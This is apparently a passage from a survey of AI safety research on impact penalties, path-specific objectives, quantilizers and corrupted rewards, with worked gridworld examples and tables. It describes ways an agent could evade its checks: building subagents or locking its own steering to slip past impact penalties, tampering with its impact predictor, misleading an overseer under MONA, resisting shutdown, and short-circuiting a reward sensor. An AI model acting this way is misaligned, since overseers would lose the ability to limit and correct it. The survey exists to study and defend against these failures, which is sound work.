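| AUP, λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| AUP, λ = 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| AUP, λ = 5 | 0 | 0 |

Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score. At λ = 0.1, the agent therefore avoided about half the damage with almost no loss of reward. This is a smaller improvement than you would expect from the 28% in the main comparison. When the agent avoided most of the remaining damage, it lost most of its usefulness.

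Adding auxiliary rewards made the agent worse, although more of them should protect more goals. With four, its reward fell to 9.6 and its side-effect score rose to 3.77, and with eight its reward was 0.2. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli could not explain this. They suspected that one auxiliary reward was enough because destroying a pattern lowers the value of most goals at once. That would support the argument for random goals, but it doesn't explain why adding more of them did harm.

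In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. When every episode took place in a new level, the best AUP setting earned the same reward as PPO, but its side-effect score was only about a fifth lower (3.95 against 5.04). The penalty also limits only the agent's final behaviour, so the agent can do serious damage during training.

These experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and their agents learned one kind of game from scratch. In 2022 Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used a stricter test on Options and Damage, scoring agents on many possible true rewards that the agents found out only at the tenth step. Recent work has moved to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes in these agents when evaluating a finished agent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications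 from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns the gridworld for side effects into a database migration, and *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts AUP by replacing its Q-values with other scores and adjusting λ as the agent runs.

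## What goes wrong with definitions of impact?

The penalties in these experiments worked when the researchers had found a suitable baseline, weight and auxiliary reward for a small world. Researchers also hoped for a measure that would work anywhere, even in an AI far more capable than its designers. Turner listed sixteen properties that such a measure should have. It should be compatible with any goal, any environment and any way of representing the world. Larger and less reversible changes should incur larger penalties. The agent should have no reason to resist correction or to undo its own good work, and its designers should know before they switch it on how much impact it could have.

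In 2020 Turner gave up the list as a way to grade impact measures. The list is still a good starting point because several of its requirements conflict.

### Requirements that conflict

Turner wanted a penalty for plans that would do great harm if somebody switched the agent off halfway, such as juggling bombs. Inaction rollouts provide this penalty because they assume the agent stops after its next action. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent with this penalty cannot sensibly jump, since the rollout includes the jump but not the landing. They suggest predicting what would happen if the agent kept following its current policy. The agent could then jump, but it could also juggle bombs, since it expects to catch them.

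Turner also wanted to avoid *clinginess* and *scapegoating*. A clingy agent counts every broken vase as its own impact, so it stops people from breaking theirs. If the designers exclude whatever other people do, the agent can scapegoat, escaping the penalty by getting someone else to break the vase. Turner suspected that designers would have to choose between these problems with any penalty based on the state of the world, and that the choice would require a judgement about values.

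The list of sixteen requirements leaves out usefulness. Suppose a task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. A designer could add 2 to any impact measure's penalty for everything except doing nothing. The new measure would meet most of the requirements about as well as the old one, but the agent would never act.

The most troublesome requirement is that the measure be *value-agnostic*, meaning that an agent could calculate it without knowing much about what people want. Turner's reason was that people need an impact penalty in case they fail to teach an AI their values. If the penalty also relied on learned values, the same mistake could make it fail too. And if a measure could reliably tell good changes from bad ones, designers would hardly need a penalty, because they could have the AI pursue the good changes directly.

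### Harmless changes can be larger than harmful ones

Lindner and colleagues divide the true reward into one part for the task and another for everything else in the environment. Designers can describe the task fairly well, but the second part covers anything that might go wrong. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part, based on the assumption that people have already arranged the world largely to suit themselves, so large changes tend to be bad.

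Even if that is true on average, the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its rate of production. The plant could use various unknown reactions, each with different waste products. The designers subtract a penalty from the reward for the mass of waste, relative to an idle plant.

Suppose one reaction makes 100 units of product and 10 tonnes of toxic waste, and another makes 100 units and 40 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per tonne of by-product, the toxic reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the harmless one scores 100 − 40λ. The toxic reaction scores higher for every λ above zero, so raising the penalty never makes the AI choose the harmless one, and when λ is above 10 the AI shuts the plant. The designers could add a larger penalty for poisons, but they would have to know which poisons the plant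 might produce.

The same penalty discourages unexpected benefits. If the AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but the removal would count as impact.

A penalty on lost options might separate the two reactions, since poison interferes with more goals than oxygen does. But AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, and a control system can open and close its valves equally well whether or not the town downstream has drinking water. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead rules out actions that would do unacceptable harm to the people affected, then lets the agent pursue its objective using the remaining actions. Lindner and colleagues note that designers could also choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what they value, such as clean water. The designers would then be specifying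 values again, with the usual risk of leaving something out.

### When doing nothing is a poor baseline

The chemical plant can at least do nothing safely, unlike a driver at speed. But even a harmless baseline leaves the problem of offsetting, since the agent should close the door it opened but should not put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed rewarding the agent in every state in which its task is complete, so that it would lose reward by returning the vase. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this:

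- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore harm that follows from completing the task.
- Many tasks have no moment of completion.
- An agent that earns reward for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to stop people from shutting it down.

They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it affects. An arrow leads from the goal, "vase off the belt", to "vase intact", so the agent must not break the vase afterwards. The open door helps the agent reach its goal but is not a result of reaching it, so the agent may close the door. The graph adds the information that a baseline lacks, but somebody has to supply the graph, and the method covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

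In a chaotic environment, moving an arm can change next month's weather, which makes it hard to choose λ, the weight on the impact penalty. A high λ keeps the agent still, while a low one lets it move even though the impact measure may not distinguish ordinary changes in the weather from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues don't want to hide these changes by weakening the agent's predictions, since the agent needs those predictions to avoid side effects. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they recommend comparing probabilities instead of single futures, but they knew of no concrete method for doing so.

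### Can a measure without values protect what people care about?

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI alignment podcast, Daniel Filan asked Krakovna how an ordinary disturbance of the weather differs from a hurricane steered at an important city, except that people care more about the hurricane. She answered that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher.

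Suppose people had valued human superiority at the board game Go above almost everything else. DeepMind's program AlphaGo would then have caused a catastrophe by beating the best human players. A value-agnostic measure of impact must score its victory the same in that world as in ours, because the physical events are the same. Any limit on impact strict enough to prevent the catastrophe in that world would therefore also forbid a harmless program in ours.

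*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates two uses of a baseline that are easy to confuse. One is to penalise distance from the inactive agent, as side-effect penalties do. The other is to calculate how much value the inactive agent achieves and judge whether other behaviour does better or worse. Kosoy proposed a similar standard in 2021, based on an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. By such a standard, the plant that releases oxygen passes and the plant that poisons the river fails. But applying the standard requires the true reward, so it helps define catastrophe but doesn't give designers a penalty they can calculate.

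One reply is to give up strict neutrality and ask only that impact be easier to learn than the whole of human values. Naiff and Goel give a reason to expect that it is. If the AI will end up taking only low-impact actions, the measure has to be accurate only for those, and for all other actions it only has to steer the AI back towards low impact. This would help with an AI that might dismantle the moon, but less with the chemical plant, where the AI chooses between two ordinary reactions and the measure has to rank them correctly.

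Turner's reply is more ambitious and, for catastrophes, more convincing. He conjectured that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly because gaining power helps with almost any goal. If so, a penalty on the agent's own power could prevent catastrophes without information about human values. An auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on would be a crude measure of power, since resources and influence help it stay on. The plant could still poison the river, because that takes no extra power. But the AI would have no incentive to take over the country to increase production, as long as the measure tracked its actual power.

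### An agent that builds another agent

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how an agent could gain power without raising its measured power. In his gridworld, a robot, A, is rewarded when any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward comes when a robot steps on a red button. The impact penalty depends on how much A's ability to earn this auxiliary reward changes. A also has the parts to build a second robot, or *subagent*.

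Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the auxiliary reward is 1 and A starts eight moves from the red button, so it can attain 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes one move from the red one, where A could attain 0.9. Under the inaction baseline, A would get a penalty of 0.47 there, so it might take a much longer route. But if A stays where it is and the subagent takes the short route, the penalty is zero, because it depends only on how quickly A could reach the red button.

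Building the subagent need not incur a penalty either. With the stepwise inaction baseline, A could proceed as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. A's quickest way to earn the auxiliary reward is still to walk to the red button, so its attainable reward stays the same.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the blue button without restriction.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. Because of the two idle turns, the subagent cannot yet help or hinder A.
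4. It does nothing from then on. The penalty now compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

Inaction rollouts make this harder because A does nothing in either the imagined future or the real one, so the subagent can no longer behave well in the first and badly in the second. Armstrong therefore also analyses the inaction baseline, where the result depends on whether the penalty covers gains or losses.

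A penalty on losses still mostly works when A can build a subagent. If A has to give its own legs to the subagent, A can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty, unless the subagent would press the button on A's orders. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it still works. A penalty on gains mostly fails, because A can build a subagent that it does not control. AUP penalises both, so to avoid a penalty A needs a subagent that would obey an order to press the red button, but no sooner than A could originally have pressed it. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card.

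The subagent is still not completely free. If it pressed the red button on its way, A's attainable reward would rise as the subagent approached the button, and A would incur the penalty. But the penalty now limits only *actually* affecting the red button, rather than A's *ability* to affect it. This is a much weaker limit, because AUP was meant to keep the agent from acquiring dangerous abilities in the first place.

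Banning subagents would not solve the problem. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the blue button could replace the second robot, and it is unclear what the boulder "could" do if it had another goal. Naiff and Goel add that an agent might persuade a person to act for it. In Armstrong's general version, A acts without a helper. If it can lock its steering so that it cannot turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button without ever becoming able to reach it quickly. Any agent that can restrict its own future actions can lower its measured power this way.

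These examples are hand-made, and real designers might use many auxiliary rewards. Armstrong argues that the loophole is general because a subagent could usually either help or hinder A. If one way of behaving would raise A's attainable reward above the baseline and another would lower it below, some mixture of the two should keep it at the baseline. The subagent only needs to find the right mixture for whichever reward A would be pursuing. This is plausible for a very capable agent, though it may be hard to arrange while the subagent is still being built.

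A commenter on Armstrong's post considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, but saw that this would give the agent a reason to keep people from getting good at the auxiliary goals. This is the clinginess problem again, caused by the formula not distinguishing people from subagents. The commenter compared the subagent to a couple's son who breaks a vase, and doubted that a simple formula could decide who was responsible. Turner replied that responsibility was the wrong thing to look for.

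Turner's own remedy was to use the agent's task reward as the auxiliary reward. An agent gains power to do better at its task, so a penalty for becoming better at the task should cover every useful kind of power. Armstrong replied that an agent, A, could avoid the penalty while building a subagent. A programs the subagent to hold A back for one turn if the subagent is finished on schedule, but to start work immediately if it is finished one turn late. A expects the same reward whether it continues building or pauses for a turn, so building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, A does nothing forever. Turner agreed that this was a real problem but thought a better definition of inaction might solve it, since many earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be faults in particular designs.

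### Small effects that add up

Several AIs can do great harm together even if none of them uses a loophole. Suppose a river becomes lethal once it contains 1,000 tonnes of a chemical, and 2,000 plants each release one tonne. Each plant's AI measures its impact by comparing the actual river with how the river would be if only that plant had stayed off. The river is lethal with either 2,000 or 1,999 tonnes, so if impact is measured in deaths, each plant's impact is zero.

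Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others. This would stop the AIs from planning around one another, but it wouldn't protect the river. If each AI assumes that the other plants are off, it compares one tonne with none, and neither amount is lethal. The same assumption let Alice and Bob deflect the asteroid, since each had a low impact if the other was off. Armstrong and Levinstein call the suggestion a patch and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be well before the idea is safe.

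If the baseline were a world in which all 2,000 plants are off, the measured impact would include the deaths. But an AI that shut down its own plant would not reduce its penalty, because the river would still be lethal. The AIs would have to choose a policy together, or one designer would have to choose it for all of them.

### A penalty that depends on the AI's own predictions

An AI has to calculate its impact penalty with its own predictor, which it may be able to alter. In the earlier paperclip factory example, with a weight of 1, the modest plan scored 0.87 and taking over the neighbouring factory scored 0.6. If the AI altered its predictor to predict no impact for any plan, the takeover would score 1.0.

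Whether the AI has a reason to modify the predictor depends on how the designers define impact. If the current predictor evaluates the change, the AI foresees that it would then take over the other factory, which scores only 0.6, so it doesn't make the change. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this defence but do not find it fully reassuring. If the designers define impact as "the output of that box over there", the AI can raise its score by modifying the box. A sloppy definition might also omit the step that prepares the predictor's inputs, which the AI could alter instead.

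Naiff and Goel think an AI may have a stronger incentive to make itself believe its actions have little impact than to tamper with its reward signal. Tampering with the reward gets the AI a higher number, but believing its impact is small also frees it to pursue its goal in the real world.

The predictor can also change simply because the AI learns something new. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person losing their religion and no longer seeing private blasphemy as serious. An AI might first describe a river by its fish and plants, and later by the concentrations of thousands of chemicals. A measure defined in terms of fish would then have to be redefined, and the definition that seems natural to the AI may no longer match what people care about. This conflicts with Turner's requirement that the measure should not depend on how the agent represents the world.

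Naiff and Goel suggest teaching an AI about impact only after it has learned how the world works. Developers would then train a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, without changing the AI's model of the world. The problem would return whenever that model improved. In 2023 they found almost no research on how tampering or a changing model affects impact measures.

Agents outside the laboratory also see only part of their surroundings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents, because the measures need observable states and work mainly in simple settings such as gridworlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that the original AUP has no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and no guarantee about how often the agent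 will fall short of that level.

### Removing the incentive instead of measuring the impact

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes choosing the parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its goal, and training the agent so that it gains nothing by influencing them. This doesn't require measuring how much the agent changes the world. For example, a system that recommends articles can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Designers might not know which tastes people ought to have, but they can still remove the system's incentive to change them.

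Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers cannot, or should not, write a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate influence could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from the agent's action to the things it affects, and from those to its reward. The agent has a *control incentive* over something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove every chain that passes through the delicate state Z. The agent chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of

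U(a, π, Z_ā).

U is the total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is how the delicate state Z would have developed under a default action ā. The agent's reward includes the effects of its action on the rest of the world, but is calculated as though Z had developed without its influence.

In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so their agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path.

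| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward minus 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. Unlike an agent with an impact penalty, it has no reason to reverse changes to the delicate state or to prevent changes that other people make, so it avoids both offsetting and interference.

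A second experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and more loyal when they clicked. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as fair to influence. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system chose articles at random.

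The experiment illustrates that the method's safety depends on the delicate state being *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a suitable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They found no general way to prove stability, and they point out that several earlier methods had relied on it without saying so. A user's political views, for example, may be unstable in this sense. If the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, a recommender with no incentive to change the user's politics will still radicalise them by recommending good matches.

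For the same reason, a path-specific objective would not protect the river below the chemical plant. The poison is only a by-product and doesn't help the plant earn reward, so the method has no incentive to remove. The method prevents an AI from using people's beliefs or positions as tools, but designers still need a penalty or a rule to limit by-products.

Designers also have to draw the causal graph and observe at least part of the delicate state. For effects more than one step ahead, experiments alone cannot show how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate state, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. The method therefore depends on human values too, but people only have to say which things an AI should not use, without ranking every state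 those things could be in.

The standard definition of a control incentive leaves out cases in which an AI changes what people want as an accidental side effect of optimisation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader definition that includes them.

*MONA* (2025) applies the narrower definition to training. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. MONA instead trains the agent on each action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that action. The paper proves that the agent then has a control incentive only over the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It gains nothing by setting up a later state, as A did when it built the subagent, unless the overseer approves of the step. But it could gain by misleading the overseer, because it still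 has an incentive to control the approval.

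## Does choosing a good action instead of the best one limit the damage?

Conservative optimisation, unlike an impact penalty, weakens the AI's search for high-scoring plans. Its simplest form is *satisficing*, which means accepting any action whose expected score reaches a threshold.

In the paperclip factory, the modest plan made 900 paperclips and taking over the neighbouring factory made 1,000. A satisficer with a threshold of 900 could choose either plan, since both are good enough. Its choice depends on details such as the order in which it considers them. If the threshold is 950, only the takeover qualifies. Lowering the threshold allows additional harmless plans, but it still allows the takeover.

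A satisficer might also build a maximiser, in which case its own restraint would not limit the damage. If its target is at least 900 paperclips, handing the factory over to an unrestricted AI that makes as many as it can is an acceptable plan, because that AI will almost certainly make at least 900.

A later variant gives the agent a target range instead of a threshold. The *Quantilization* index page on the online forum LessWrong lists a project that Jobst Heitzig announced in 2023 and a series of posts on *aspiration-based designs* from April 2024. An aspiration might be an expected total between 880 and 920 paperclips, so the agent gains nothing by making a million. The agent works out which totals it could still reach after each possible action, chooses actions that keep the expected total in the range, and carries a suitable target forward to the next step.

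The upper limit removes the reason to overshoot, but it doesn't restrict how the agent reaches the target. For example, the agent could toss a coin and either make nothing or seize another factory and make 1,800 paperclips, and its expected total would still be 900. Designers therefore need a further rule for choosing among plans that meet the target, such as preferring predictable results or low impact. Preferring low impact brings back the problem of defining impact.

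### How a quantilizer chooses

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a form of satisficing that depends on how familiar an action is as well as how well it scores. Her *quantilizer* needs a proxy reward, a base distribution B and a number q between 0 and 1. B(a) is the probability of action a under familiar behaviour, such as a person's. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by expected proxy reward.
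2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities under B add up to q. If the last one would exceed q, keep only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the probability kept for each.

Suppose the designers of Armstrong's airport car have a large record of human drives, and q is 0.1.

| Way of driving | Minutes | Share of human drives | Share of the quantilizer's drives |
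|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping red lights | 25 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Speeding | 30 | 3.9% | 39% |
| Brisk but legal | 35 | 16% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 40 | 80% | 0% |

The two fastest kinds of drive make up 4% of the record, so the quantilizer fills the remaining 6% of its top tenth with brisk drives. Dividing each of these shares by 0.1 gives the last column. The quantilizer's average trip takes about 33 minutes, compared with nearly 39 for the human drivers. A maximiser would take 25 minutes and jump the lights every time.

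When q is 1, the quantilizer samples actions from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes more like a maximiser that can use only actions people sometimes take. A designer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from a model of human behaviour and choosing at random among the 100 that score best.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's proposal, gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer. It could do so by making another fatal illness more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A maximiser whose goal mentioned only cancer might do this, but a quantilizer probably would not, because hardly any human would try it.

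### The guarantee, and why it holds

Taylor's main result bounds the harm from whatever the proxy reward leaves out. The *hidden cost* c(a) of an action a is the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true value. Nobody needs to know these costs, but the proof assumes that none is negative. Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses a.

1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q. Actions that the quantilizer keeps in full have a probability of exactly B(a)/q. The action at the cut-off may have less, and the rest have zero.
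2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) gives Q(a)·c(a) ≤ B(a)·c(a)/q. The inequality keeps its direction because c(a) is not negative.
3. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of familiar behaviour. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the people it learned from, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

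For example, suppose jumping red lights is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, and the other drives do no hidden harm. The expected hidden harm per trip is then equivalent to losing 1 minute for the human drivers, 10 minutes for the quantilizer (the most the bound allows), and 1,000 minutes for the maximiser.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. If one familiar action in a million is catastrophic and q is 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten thousand chance of choosing a catastrophic action each time, even if the proxy gives that action an enormous score. The quantilizer is therefore a direct defence against extremal Goodhart, as long as the actions on which the proxy is badly wrong are rare in familiar behaviour.

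### In what sense no other rule does better

A designer might want to keep the expected hidden cost within t times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. To guarantee this, the agent must not choose any action more than t times as often as people do. Suppose t is 10 and the car jumps red lights on 2% of its trips, which is 20 times the human rate. If jumping red lights is the only action with a hidden cost, the car's expected cost is 20 times the human one, which is double the limit.

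Under this cap, the agent earns the highest expected proxy reward by choosing the best action as often as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy reward.

Taylor's guarantee is about the worst case, and it is the best available to a designer who knows only that familiar behaviour does little hidden harm on average. A designer who knew that speeding was dangerous and that brisk driving was not could do better than a quantilizer by removing the drives that involved speeding.

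The result also shows a weakness in some other ways of combining imitation with optimisation. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that add a bonus for familiar behaviour to the proxy reward and then take the single action with the highest total. If actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the base distribution gives any exact angle a probability of zero, so an agent that always picks one angle can do unlimited hidden harm, even if the angle looks familiar. A KL penalty on the agent's whole distribution avoids this, but it limits the average of log(Q(a)/B(a)), whereas a quantilizer limits Q(a)/B(a) for every action.

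### Choosing q

If the expected hidden cost of familiar behaviour is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises the expected proxy reward but weakens this guarantee. In the airport car example, the proxy reward is the minutes saved compared with an ordinary drive.

| q | Expected minutes saved | Guaranteed true reward if k = 0.1 | Guaranteed true reward if k = 1 |
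|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | −2.9 |
| 0.04 | 10.1 | 7.6 | −14.9 |
| 0.001 | 15 | −85 | −985 |

The best q rises from 0.04 when k is 0.1 to 0.2 when k is 1. If k is above about 1.2, the guarantee is negative for every q, so a designer who relied on it would leave the car in the garage.

In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year as his paper, Carey explains that quantilizing offers a better guarantee than imitation when some fairly common actions score much higher than average, as the brisk drives do here. Otherwise, imitation is the better choice. Moving q towards zero almost never gives the best guarantee, because k/q grows without limit while the proxy reward usually does not.

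The calculation needs k, the average harm from things the designers left out of the proxy. To estimate k, they would have to judge the true value of ordinary behaviour, including its rare disasters. That is easier than listing everything people care about, but designers can't do it from a record of proxy rewards alone.

### When the base distribution is the problem

If people cause a catastrophe in one action out of a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one as often as once in ten actions. Designers also may not know how safe the base distribution is. If none of 10,000 recorded actions was catastrophic, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a rate of about three in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the bound on the risk is then about 3% per choice. Confirming that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million records without a catastrophe.

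A safe base distribution can also produce useful actions too rarely. Suppose only one in a billion of the research plans people might write would cure a certain disease. A quantilizer needs a q of around one billionth to have a good chance of choosing such a plan, but the guarantee then allows a billion times the hidden harm of human planning. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

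The base distribution can change once people know how the selection works. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Suppose a school hires at random from the teachers with the top 10% of scores, and only 1% of all teachers coach their pupils for the test at the expense of real learning. Then at most a tenth of the teachers it picks from will be doing this. But a reply pointed out that all the teachers might learn to exploit the measure, and then there would be no reason to expect a limit on the gap between test scores and real performance.

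Quantilizing can also lose benefits that the proxy does not measure. Suppose some of the slowest drivers arrive late because they stopped to help at an accident. The quantilizer never selects their drives, so it never stops to help. Taylor's bound does not cover this loss, because stopping to help has a negative hidden cost.

Carey worked out how the best strategy depends on what the proxy might leave out:

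| What the proxy leaves out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, but no benefits above a known limit | quantilizing, with a suitable q |
| Benefits of any size, but no harms above a known limit | imitation or full optimisation, depending on the numbers |
| Harms and benefits of any size | imitation |

He thought a fully general, autonomous AI probably belongs in the last row, since its actions could have very large effects of either kind far into the future. Quantilizing might still suit narrower tasks in which the AI only has to do somewhat better than a person and is unlikely to eliminate a large unseen benefit. In 2019 he considered it an open question whether any important task was like this.

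### Long sequences of choices

Taylor's bound applies to one choice, and the risk adds up when the agent makes many. If the bound allows a one in ten thousand risk of catastrophe per choice, it allows one expected catastrophe over 10,000 choices. If the risks are independent and as high as the bound allows, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. For people making the same choices, the chance would be about 1%.

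A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time can also combine ordinary steps into a plan that people would rarely carry out. Suppose a fraud takes five steps, and people take each one 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. They would complete all five by chance once in 100,000 attempts. If each step scores highest when the agent reaches it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all five with certainty. Each choice stays within the limit of 10 times the human rate, but the fraud becomes 100,000 times as common. Over n steps, the factor of 1/q can grow to (1/q)ⁿ.

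Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at 1/q, so the fraud would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of happening. But risk still builds up over many choices. People already have about a 1% chance of catastrophe over the 10,000 choices, so with q = 0.01 the bound for the whole plan is close to 100%.

Choosing among complete plans also makes the agent much less useful. Suppose each of 10,000 choices adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the proxy reward, with a standard deviation of 1. Picking from the top 1% at every choice raises the expected total by about 26,700. Picking from the top 1% of complete plans raises it by only about 267, because good and bad choices mostly cancel out within each plan. The designer can recover some of the loss by reducing q, but this weakens the guarantee.

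### Building a maximiser by a familiar route

Quantilizing partly answers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. According to MIRI's summary, building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If people would hand over control to an unrestricted maximiser once in a billion choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million.

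This protection comes entirely from the base distribution, since the agent has no separate reason to keep quantilizing. Suppose the base distribution consists of what software engineers do, and 1% of their actions are to start a program that optimises something without a limit. If these actions have the highest expected proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one of them every time. Similarly, if engineers often improve the decision procedures of their own software, a quantilizer that imitates them could replace its random choice with a search for the maximum, and the bound would not apply to anything it did after that.

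Designers could exclude such actions from the base distribution only if they could recognise them. An agent could also hire a person or use an existing program to optimise on its behalf. The subagents Armstrong described cause a similar problem for impact penalties.

### Corrupted rewards

The proxy reward can also be wrong because of a faulty sensor or a software bug. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which produces the maximum reading. An agent that maximises its observed reward will stay in the shower. If any state might have a false reading of any size, no agent can be sure of doing much better than the worst possible agent, so Everitt and colleagues looked for assumptions under which an agent could do well.

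They suppose that at most m of the N states have false readings, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. More exactly, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, and picks one at random to stay in, without using any record of human behaviour. The agent is safe because it is equally likely to pick any state on its list, and few of them can be corrupt.

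At least (1 − δ)N states should be on the list, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). Otherwise, the true reward is at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ · (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

If m of the N states are corrupt, the lower bound on expected true reward is highest when the threshold δ is 1 − √(m/N), where the bound equals (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the expected true reward is at least about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an agent that simply maximises observed reward can get almost no true reward.

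Randomness alone does not give this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many possible actions, of which one leads to a good state and the rest lead to a corrupt one. If the agent picks actions at random, it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantilizer that chooses between the two states goes to the good one half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies isn't enough either, because thousands of them might earn their reward from the same faulty sensor. The general version of the agent therefore looks for policies that earn their rewards in different states. Everitt and colleagues think this version needs too much data, memory and computing time to be practical.

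They tested the simple version in a small gridworld. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0. One to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method that learns Q-values from experience and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with a "softmax" version that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

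| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

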